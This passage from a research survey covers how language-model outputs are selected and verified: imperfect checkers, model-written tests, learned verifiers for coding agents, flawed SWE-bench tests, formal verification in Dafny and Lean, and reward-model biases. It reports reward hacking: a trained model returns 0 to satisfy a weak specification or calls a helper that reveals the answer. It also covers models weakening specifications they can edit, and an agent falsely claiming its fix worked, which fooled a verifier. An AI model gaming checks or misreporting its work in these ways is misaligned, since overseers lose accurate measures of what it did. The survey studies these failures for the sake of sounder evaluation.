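Iyengar derives a formula for a checker that makes mistakes. Suppose a candidate is correct with probability p, the checker accepts correct candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, and the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. Let a = τp be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and let s = τp + f(1 − p) be the chance that it is accepted at all. If the candidates are independent, the chance of returning a correct one is

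(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The table shows the result when 10% of candidates are correct and the checker accepts 90% of those.

| Candidates | Coverage | Right choice if f = 10% | Right choice if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
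| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 91% |

Accuracy under this kind of selection levels off and never gets worse, because the checker doesn't rank the candidates it accepts. Picking the highest score moves accuracy towards that of the very highest-scoring candidates, which can be higher or lower than a/s.

Asking several judges doesn't necessarily raise the limit. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on two sets of questions. On mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges instead of one call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra calls made almost no difference to the final results. On graduate-level science questions, fewer wrong answers fooled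 most of the judges, and nine calls improved the result by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidates.

The best selector also changed between the two sets. A score that combined many weak verifiers picked the right mathematics answer in 86% to 93% of cases, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge. Iyengar recommends marking a small sample of candidates from the intended task before choosing a method.

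### Tests that a model writes

Many programming requests come with few tests or none. In 2022, Chen and colleagues addressed this with CodeT, which asks the language model to write tests as well as programs. Because the tests can be wrong, CodeT also considers how many programs agree. It groups the programs that pass the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. If five programs pass four tests and three others pass eight, the groups score 20 and 24, so CodeT chooses the group of three.

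*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler count, choosing the candidate program that passes the most tests. The model writes several tests for each candidate, with that candidate in view, and the system runs every candidate on all the tests. With ten candidates and five tests for each, the system runs each program on 50 tests. Pooling the tests is important because a test written with one program in view may repeat that program's mistake.

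The method works only if the tests accept correct programs and separate them from wrong ones. In the earlier example, every program that ran passes a test with [4,1,3], so this test can't help choose among them. A test stating that [5,5,2] gives 5 does separate the groups, but if the user wanted 2, it is what researchers call a toxic test, one that rejects the correct programs and accepts wrong ones.

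### Combining tests with a learned score

Selection takes more computation with coding agents. An agent is a language model that works through many steps, reading files, editing code and running commands, so each candidate is a whole attempt that ends in a patch. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects. An attempt counts as successful if its patch passes hidden tests, though wrong patches occasionally pass them too.

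*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two selectors on 26 attempts at each problem by one agent. The first selector used the project's existing tests to exclude patches that broke other functions, then chose the patch that passed the most tests written by a second agent for the reported fault. The second was a learned verifier that read the whole attempt, including the agent's notes, and estimated the probability that it had succeeded.

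| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Learned verifier | 42.8% |
| Tests and learned verifier | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 attempts | 64.4% |

The two selectors reached almost the same accuracy but had different weaknesses. The tests often produced ties. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the best-ranked correct patch from the best-ranked wrong one. Many tests didn't reproduce the fault, so they passed even on the unrepaired program. Others contained errors that made the correct patch fail. Toxic tests were rare, but for a few problems they made up as much as 10% of the total.

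The learned verifier rarely produces ties because its score is continuous, but it relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a verifier on the patches alone, the share of problems solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt, the agent wrote that the fix worked and that it had handled the special cases. The verifier rated the attempt a success, giving these remarks more weight than any other passage. Such remarks don't affect tests, which run only the code.

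Combining two selectors helps most when they accept different wrong candidates. Suppose 30% of patches are correct, and each selector accepts 90% of the correct patches and 20% of the wrong ones. With either selector alone, 66% of the accepted patches are correct. If their errors are independent, both selectors accept 81% of the correct patches and 4% of the wrong ones, so 90% of the patches they both accept are correct. Shared errors would reduce this benefit, as they do in ensembles of reward models.

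Jain and colleagues' combined method first keeps the patches that the learned verifier ranks highest. It then adds each patch's learned score, a number between 0 and 1, to the number of tests it passes, so the learned score only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. For example, if three remaining patches pass 7, 7 and 6 tests and have learned scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, their totals are 7.3, 7.8 and 6.9, and the method chooses the second. Keeping only the highest-ranked patches in the first step raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it removed some bad patches that toxic tests would have favoured.

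Improving the tests was also more efficient than making more attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the combined method solved 47.6% of problems. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the agent that wrote the tests raised it to 49.3%.

### A stronger learned scorer

The plateau near 43% isn't a general limit on learned verifiers. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a larger verifier and compared it with earlier selectors on 32 attempts by each of two stronger agents.

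| Selector | Type | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | Tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Learned | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | Learned | 62.0% | 74.6% |

For the stronger agent, three of the four earlier selectors did slightly worse choosing among 32 attempts than the agent did with a single attempt. The differences were four to ten problems out of 500, so they may be noise, but making 32 times as many attempts clearly didn't help.

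The length of the attempts may be one reason. Most earlier learned verifiers could read about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and only 12.5% of the attempts were that short. When Shum and colleagues applied the same limit to SWE-RM, the attempts it chose solved 67.4% of the tasks, also hardly better than a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could read every attempt, and the ones it chose solved 74.4%.

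Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally improved as the pool grew, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to verifiers mistakenly giving high scores to unfamiliar attempts, the same cause suggested earlier for other reward models.

The table doesn't show whether a strong learned scorer makes tests unnecessary. It lists DeepSWE's tests and learned verifier separately, although DeepSWE was designed to combine them, and it has no entry for SWE-RM combined with tests. Running tests requires a working copy of each project's software. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off: tests are closer to the actual behaviour but take a lot of work to set up, while learned scores take less work but are sensitive to style.

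A selector can also reject too many candidates. Iyengar tested a learned verifier on Jain and colleagues' attempts and let the system submit a patch only if the verifier scored it above 0.5. With one attempt per problem, this lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches. A strict threshold helped only with four or more attempts per problem.

### Letting attempts check one another

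Several studies from 2026 compare the attempts with one another, which requires no trained verifier. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on each of the 500 problems. Each run produced a patch and a set of tests, and the system ran every set on every patch.

| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 334 to 343 |
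| Each patch judged by its own tests | 346 |
| First patch in an order based on size | 362 |
| Each patch judged by all attempts' tests | 376 |
| Perfect choice among eight attempts | 408 |

An attempt's own tests were almost useless for selection, probably because an agent that has misunderstood the problem writes tests with the same misunderstanding. Tests from the other attempts are less likely to share it. All eight attempts solved 234 of the problems and none solved 92, so the choice mattered for the remaining 174. Testing each patch with everyone's tests led to a correct choice for 142 of them. The simple rule based on size already managed 128, so much of the gain did not depend on tests. (The benchmark's official evaluation counted 374 solved problems instead of 376.)

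A system can also look for agreement without running any code. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a method that makes four attempts and submits the patch that agrees most with the others. It measures agreement by passing each patch through the language model again and comparing the model's internal activity across patches. This avoids the work of running tests, but like any vote, it can select a mistake that several attempts share.

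Such shared mistakes are common. Iyengar examined the official results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified. All of them failed on the same 26 problems, and more than 95% of them failed on 67. Drawing candidates from several models therefore helps less than it would if their failures were independent. For one pair of models on the competition mathematics problems, the expected gain from mixing under independence was five percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

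Even when every candidate patch is wrong, combining edits from several of them may produce a correct one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, break patches into small edits, look for edits that several patches support, and either choose a patch or assemble a new one. This decision uses no tests or model and takes about three milliseconds per fault. The method repaired dozens of faults that no single source of patches had repaired.

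*LatentSift* (2026) still combines tests with a learned verifier, but reduces the computation needed for checking by replacing the first round of scoring with a lighter filter. With 16 attempts from each of three agents, it used 49% to 62% fewer tokens for checking and solved the same share of problems or more.

### A learned verifier against execution on the same programs

These studies differ in their agents, problems and budgets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reading a program instead of running it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) built a small test in which only the selector changes. Each of 60 tasks has a hidden program made of four operations, chosen from a set of six that includes "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate's true quality is the share of eight inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's.

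One selector runs the candidates on these eight inputs. The other is a learned verifier that Reddy and Karmakar deliberately made shallow. It predicts quality from a weighted sum of the program's length and the counts of its operations and pairs of neighbouring operations. They trained it for each task on 1,000 random programs with known quality.

They measure the verifier with a ratio called Soundness-under-Pressure:

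Snd@n = average true quality of the verifier's choice / average true quality of the best of the same n candidates.

With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so every verifier scores 1.

| Candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snd@n of the learned verifier | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.13 mainly because the best available candidate improves so much. With one candidate, average quality is 0.079. With 2,048, the best candidate has an average quality of 0.831, and the learned verifier's choice has 0.104. The quality of the verifier's choice declines after a peak near 512 candidates, but it remains slightly above that of a random candidate.

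Running the code on the eight inputs scores 1.00 at every n by definition, because the same inputs define true quality. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a shallow reader does than a perfect checker. It doesn't measure how well checkers with incomplete tests do.

A larger version of the experiment, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, weakened the result. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted that the shallow verifier's choices would get worse as the pool grew, but their average quality levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could be due to chance. A stronger verifier with 359 features kept improving and reached 0.357 with 4,096 candidates. Both still fell further behind execution, with ratios of 0.32 for the shallow verifier and 0.59 for the stronger one.

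They also tested two language models as judges of short Python programs, which the judges read but did not run. On a problem set called MBPP, the weaker judge's ratio fell from 0.84 with two candidates to 0.73 with 32. The stronger judge's ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.82, which could be chance. These figures come from 60 problems, and the researchers left out those on which all candidates were equally good. They left out half of the MBPP problems for this reason, so the programs were mostly easy for the generator, and the stronger judge's ratio might also fall clearly on harder tasks.

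The weaker judge made serious errors even on ordinary candidates. On 13% of the problems where the candidates differed in quality, it gave a score of 0.8 or more to at least one program that passed at most a fifth of the tests. Reddy and Karmakar also instructed a model to write subtly wrong programs that would fool the judge, but most of its programs were correct.

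## Audits of tests and formal specifications

Ordinary tests, unlike the inputs in Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, don't define true quality, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Many patches from early repair systems had this problem. Researchers have since looked for it in code from language models by adding tests, reading accepted programs and examining the tests themselves.

### What extra candidates can't fix

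Suppose 10% of a generator's candidates are correct, all of these pass the tests, and another 5% are wrong but also pass. A random passing candidate is then correct two times in three (10/15). Generating ten candidates instead of one raises the chance that at least one passes from 15% to 80%, but it doesn't change how often a passing candidate is correct. On a harder task, where 1% of candidates are correct and 5% are wrong but pass, a random passing candidate is correct only one time in six.

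Harder tasks therefore need stricter tests. For 90% of passing candidates to be correct, wrong programs that pass can make up at most 1.1% of all candidates on the first task and 0.11% on the second.

This ceiling is the limit a/s in Iyengar's formula for checkers that make mistakes. It matters less when there are few candidates. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong ones. If a checker accepts 0.5% of wrong programs, the success rate with ten candidates falls by at most five percentage points.

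A system can also stop at the first candidate that passes, since later ones are no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming contest problems, this used 5% to 25% less computation and had about the same success rate.

### Weak models and weak tests

HumanEval and MBPP are two widely used sets of short Python tasks. EvalPlus (Liu and colleagues, 2023) added many tests to both, producing HumanEval+ and MBPP+. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests as the checker and the extended ones to decide whether an accepted program was correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

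Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often than those from stronger models. For some weak models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unselected program from GPT-4o, so these models can't catch up by generating more programs and choosing one that passes. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

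Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. Some tasks don't state what should happen in unusual cases. Several programs failed the extended tests for one such task because they raised an error for an empty list instead of returning it. The extended tests accept only one reading of such tasks, so a program that fails them may follow another reasonable one.

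The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts. Easy tasks are usually solved within a few attempts, so most programs that pass later are for hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose that on the easy half of tasks, 90% of attempts are correct and the rest fail the tests. On the other half, 1% of attempts are correct and 5% are wrong but pass. The system submits the first program that passes, and a wrong submission loses as many points as a correct one gains.

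| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 2.5% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 50.5% | 4.9% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 53.8% | 19.2% | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 58.3% | 41.7% | 0.17 |

Extra attempts keep producing correct programs, but after the second they do more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval+. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. When the harm was greater still, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all. In some model families, false positives increased much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

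Their analysis assumes that tests never reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys*, whose samples Iyengar reanalysed, had already warned that software tests can reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how both kinds of error, together with the generator's coverage, determine how far a selection method falls short of the best possible one.

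Iyengar repeated part of the study in 2026. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. These figures measure the chance that a wrong program passes. They don't contradict Stroebl and colleagues' main result, which concerns the chance that a passing program is wrong, because that chance also depends on how often the model writes wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

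In Iyengar's data, 16 of 19 reward models also gave passing scores to wrong mathematics answers more often when the generator was stronger (a large Llama model rather than a smaller one). The difference disappeared after he adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so a stronger generator may need new tests.

In mathematics, the false positives are right answers reached by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that sampling more solutions does not eliminate them and that they are more common on harder problems. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters produced them less often than a general-purpose model with 70 billion, so a model's size alone doesn't predict the rate.

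### Patches that passed but were wrong

Many of the selection results above use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark meant to avoid bad tests. OpenAI had 93 developers screen the problems before releasing it in 2024. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined three coding systems' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. Counting these patches as failures lowered the systems' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

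PatchDiff looks for the remaining errors by using a language model to write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the generated patch, or the reverse. To help the model, it records which functions call the changed code and includes examples of how existing tests use them. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix.

One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with a certain setting switched off. The generated patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off, while the human fix corrected the check. Both removed the false error message, but PatchDiff exposed the difference by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the generated patch accepted.

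A patch that behaves differently from the human fix may still be correct, since the bug report may allow several behaviours. Wang and colleagues examined 77 such patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates success rates by a little over six percentage points. The estimate assumes that the 77 patches are typical of all those that behaved differently.

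*UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified that had too few tests and generated more tests for them. It also found errors in the program that reads the test results, so a score could be wrong even when the tests were good.

### Tests that reject correct code

Wang and colleagues studied only patches that had passed the tests, so they couldn't find correct patches that the tests had rejected. OpenAI looked for those in its February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 problems, where they demanded details of the solution that the problem didn't specify, and too wide in 18.8%, where they checked behaviour that the problem didn't mention.

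The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models found hard. But it means at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Some failures that many systems share may therefore come from the tests. If so, Iyengar's count of problems that no system solved overstates how similar the systems' weaknesses are.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the problems to tasks taken from real projects that were too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are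 unsolvable. Some of the benchmark's tests accept only the exact class names that the original developers chose. The two estimates are close enough to suggest a real problem, though they may count different flaws.

The effect on selection depends on how many correct programs the tests reject and whether wrong ones can pass. If no wrong program can pass, rejecting some correct ones only raises the number of candidates needed. In the first example, where 10% of candidates are correct and 5% are wrong but pass, rejecting correct programs also makes the choice less accurate:

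| Correct programs rejected | Correct and passing | Wrong but passing | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| Half | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Four in five | 2% | 5% | 29% |
| All | 0% | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, generating more candidates is harmful. With a few candidates, it may be that none passes and the system returns no program, but with many it will almost certainly return a wrong one.

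### What a proof covers

Formal verification replaces tests with a written specification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification has preconditions, which state what inputs the program must handle, and postconditions, which state what must be true of the output. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postconditions for every input the preconditions allow, including inputs that no test would cover.

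A specification can still omit part of what the user meant. Suppose a user wants the largest element of a list of natural numbers, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A function that returns the sum meets this specification for every list, and the verifier can prove that it does, but for [3,1,2] the function returns 6 instead of 3. Also requiring the result to be an element of the list rules out this function.

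A proof of correctness covers only the inputs that meet the specification's preconditions. If these exclude empty lists, the proof doesn't show what the program does with one. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) warn about how programs behave on inputs the specification doesn't cover. They also cite an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. The time required gives researchers a strong reason to generate specifications automatically, which can introduce mistakes.

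### Full reward for returning zero

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write verified Dafny programs. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model received full reward when the verifier accepted its program and a smaller reward when the program compiled but the proof failed. On tasks outside the training set, its average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training, while the reward on training tasks had reached 0.752.

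Much of this apparent progress may have come from faulty specifications. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned 0, which meets the specification for every input but doesn't solve the problem. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, a × b − a − b + 1, and the program just called that function.

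The verifier worked correctly in both cases, but the first specification was too weak and the second revealed the solution. Tan found these programs by reading the outputs for five validation problems, so the examples show how a model can earn full reward without doing the task, but not how often it did so.

Best-of-n could fail in the same way without any training. If the verifier is used to check candidates, a program that returns 0 passes, and its proof is much easier to write than a proof for a real solution. Such programs could therefore make up a large share of the passing candidates, even if the generator produced few of them.

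Tan then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each task on how well the specification matched the problem, how much of the solution the specification revealed, and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a broader collection, including only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks. The filter also removed very easy tasks, so not all of the 481 rejected APPS tasks have faulty specifications.

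A new training run on the filtered tasks reached a reward of only 0.247 on unseen tasks and ended at 0.097. This suggests that the original rewards had overstated the model's ability, although Tan had also changed the mix of problems and the output format.

The thesis also reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1% when a model could revise its program after reading the verifier's error messages, but the two results differ in more than feedback. The 9.7% is the final average reward of the 7-billion-parameter model after one attempt, and the 31.1% is the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model with up to four attempts. Before training, the larger model succeeded on 5.4% of the tasks.

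### Penalising weak specifications

A system that writes specifications can satisfy the verifier with the postcondition "true", which holds for any output. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs, using a reward that discourages such trivial answers. It runs each program on a set of inputs, records the outputs, and replaces them with outputs that the program could not have produced. A specification that passes the verifier receives a reward based on the share of these impossible outputs that it rejects.

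The example is a program that returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The weaker specification below excludes empty lists and requires a result at least as large as every element. The stronger one allows empty lists and, for non-empty lists, also requires the result to be one of the elements.

| Input | Impossible output | Weaker specification | Stronger specification |
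|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 (the sum) | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The verifier can accept both specifications, but one rejects 25% of the impossible outputs and the other rejects 75%. The stronger one still misses the last case because it doesn't define what the program should return for an empty list.

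On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way passed the verifier about 50% more often than one trained only to imitate examples. Its specifications also scored about 26% higher on rejecting impossible outputs. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as 50%.

A high score means the specification describes the program closely, whether or not the program does what the user wanted. If the program wrongly returned the smallest element, the recorded outputs would contain that mistake, and the best-scoring specification would require it.

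### Holding the specification fixed

A model that can edit the specification can make its task easier by weakening a postcondition, narrowing the allowed inputs, or adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents these changes from raising the score by comparing the submitted specification with the original and searching for unproved assumptions before it assigns a score.

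| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted by the verifier, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it was supposed to prove | −2 or lower |

The score for a partial proof is a weighted average of the share of requirements proved in each category, such as postconditions and safe memory use. Ma and colleagues count the requirements before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding easy statements of its own and proving them.

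On DafnyBench, a collection of programs written by people, training with this score raised the share of unseen code-writing tasks whose solutions passed the verifier from 66.1% to 93.5%. The share was 71.0% when training rewarded only complete proofs. The 93.5% result also relied on a second model to fill in missing proof steps, and without it the share was 88.7%.

A separate result depends less on the verifier. When the model also had to submit a patch for a real software project, the share of patches that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Those tests can be flawed too, but the model couldn't see them, and the verifier was not used to determine which patches passed.

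Even when the model cannot change the specification, the specification may be flawed. If the specification for Cowbell Packing requires only a non-negative result, a program that returns 0 satisfies it and earns the highest score.

### Finding broken tasks in advance

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions between a task's description and its tests before an agent starts work. The system uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that can be checked by a small trusted program called the kernel.

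1. A language model reads the description and the project's code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that the computer can run.
2. The same model separately translates the tests into Lean.
3. It then connects the two translations so that each test applies to the specification.
4. If the specification fails a test, the kernel checks a proof of the disagreement.

Withholding the tests in the first step keeps any errors in them from influencing the specification. The system can also return "inconclusive", for example when the description doesn't specify the behavior that a test checks.

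Biyani and Dvijotham changed SWE-bench tests so that they contradicted the task descriptions. SpecGuard's highest detection rate was 72.8% of the contradictions, with Claude Fable 5. It supplied a checked proof for 51.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also compared SpecGuard with a language-model judge that could read the code and tests, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| Outcome | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
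|---|---|---|
| Contradiction detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Contradiction missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The first row is calculated from the next two by subtraction. With this model, SpecGuard detected slightly fewer contradictions than the judge. It also missed far fewer, because it often gave no verdict. Its main advantages are that it provides proofs and reports uncertainty.

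The proofs show only that the Lean translations of the description and tests disagree. Biyani and Dvijotham read 60 of the proofs and judged 52 to be faithful to the originals. The other eight therefore didn't establish that the original description and tests disagree.

The share of SpecGuard's alarms that are correct depends on how many tasks contain a contradiction. If the rates in the table hold, about a third of alarms would be correct when 5% of tasks contain one, and about 80% would be correct when 30% do. The actual false alarm rate may be lower than 6%, because some of the original SWE-bench tasks probably contain contradictions of their own.

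Naturally occurring contradictions may be harder to detect than ones that researchers introduce. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 naturally occurring contradictions from recent software projects, and SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with a checked proof.

SpecGuard addresses tests that reject correct code. It shouldn't be expected to report tests that are too weak, because they don't contradict the description. For example, a test that requires only a non-negative answer to Cowbell Packing is consistent with the problem, even though a program that returns 0 passes.

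### What readers must still check

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI announced the release of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean. The manuscripts cover subjects as advanced as the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, so readers don't need to check each step of the argument. This is a much stronger guarantee than a passed test suite, and it is just as strong after thousands of failed attempts by the model, because a faulty proof can't get through by luck.

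Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims. If no object satisfies a statement's condition, the statement is true but empty. For example, "every even prime number greater than 10 is a perfect square" is easy to prove because there are no such primes. In research mathematics, such a mistake could be hidden in a definition that few people know well. Tan mentions that expert mathematicians needed a month to express one key statement of a modern proof in Lean.

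Readers should also check whether the file adds assumptions beyond the usual ones, and whether the result is new. A theorem can pass the kernel's check without being interesting. For manuscripts without a Lean proof, readers need to check the whole argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those results could contain errors.

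## Studies of outputs that no program can check

A reward model that scores advice, essays or research plans has only the text to go on, like a mathematician reading a manuscript without a formal proof. Its score can depend on the content, as far as the model can recognise mistakes there, but also on the answer's style and its resemblance to answers that labellers preferred.

A label records which answer a person preferred but not why. If careful answers also tend to be long, a reward model trained on these labels may learn to reward care, length or both.

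Most studies of bias test which of these a model rewards by using questions with known answers, or by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest as similar as possible.

### Length and layout

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. For each school arithmetic problem, they paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of about 170 words, and then with a correct answer that a language model had padded to about 480 words. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. The developers of several recent models had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes made the opposite mistake, ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

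*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to open questions. A language model rewrote each answer to add length, a list, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote that version to remove the added feature. Comparing the two rewritten versions controlled for other effects of rewriting. For each feature, the researchers collected three human verdicts on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges.

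The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. On vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people more than half the time. In comparisons involving lists, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases because people usually preferred lists too. This agreement doesn't show that a list made the answer more useful.

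In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.64 points for lists would account for that rate. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the one with the bonus wins every time, because selection takes the higher score, however small the lead. A mild preference among labellers can thus become a nearly constant one in the selected outputs.

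### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

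Another test attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favour "high" on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and a lower label on the rest. The correlation between the favoured label and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first ranged from about zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the best model. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, even though it raises the score.

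### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, which here means favouring an answer because the user suggested it. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user suggested nothing, then added a wrong or a correct suggestion to the user's message.

| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
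| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Because of the filter, ignorance of the answer can't explain the wrong choices. Language-model judges showed a similar tendency. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that those judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

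Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what best-of-n does with such a bias. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let u be the percentile of the answer's score. Selection changes the share of agreeing answers by

n × Cov(A, u^(n−1)).

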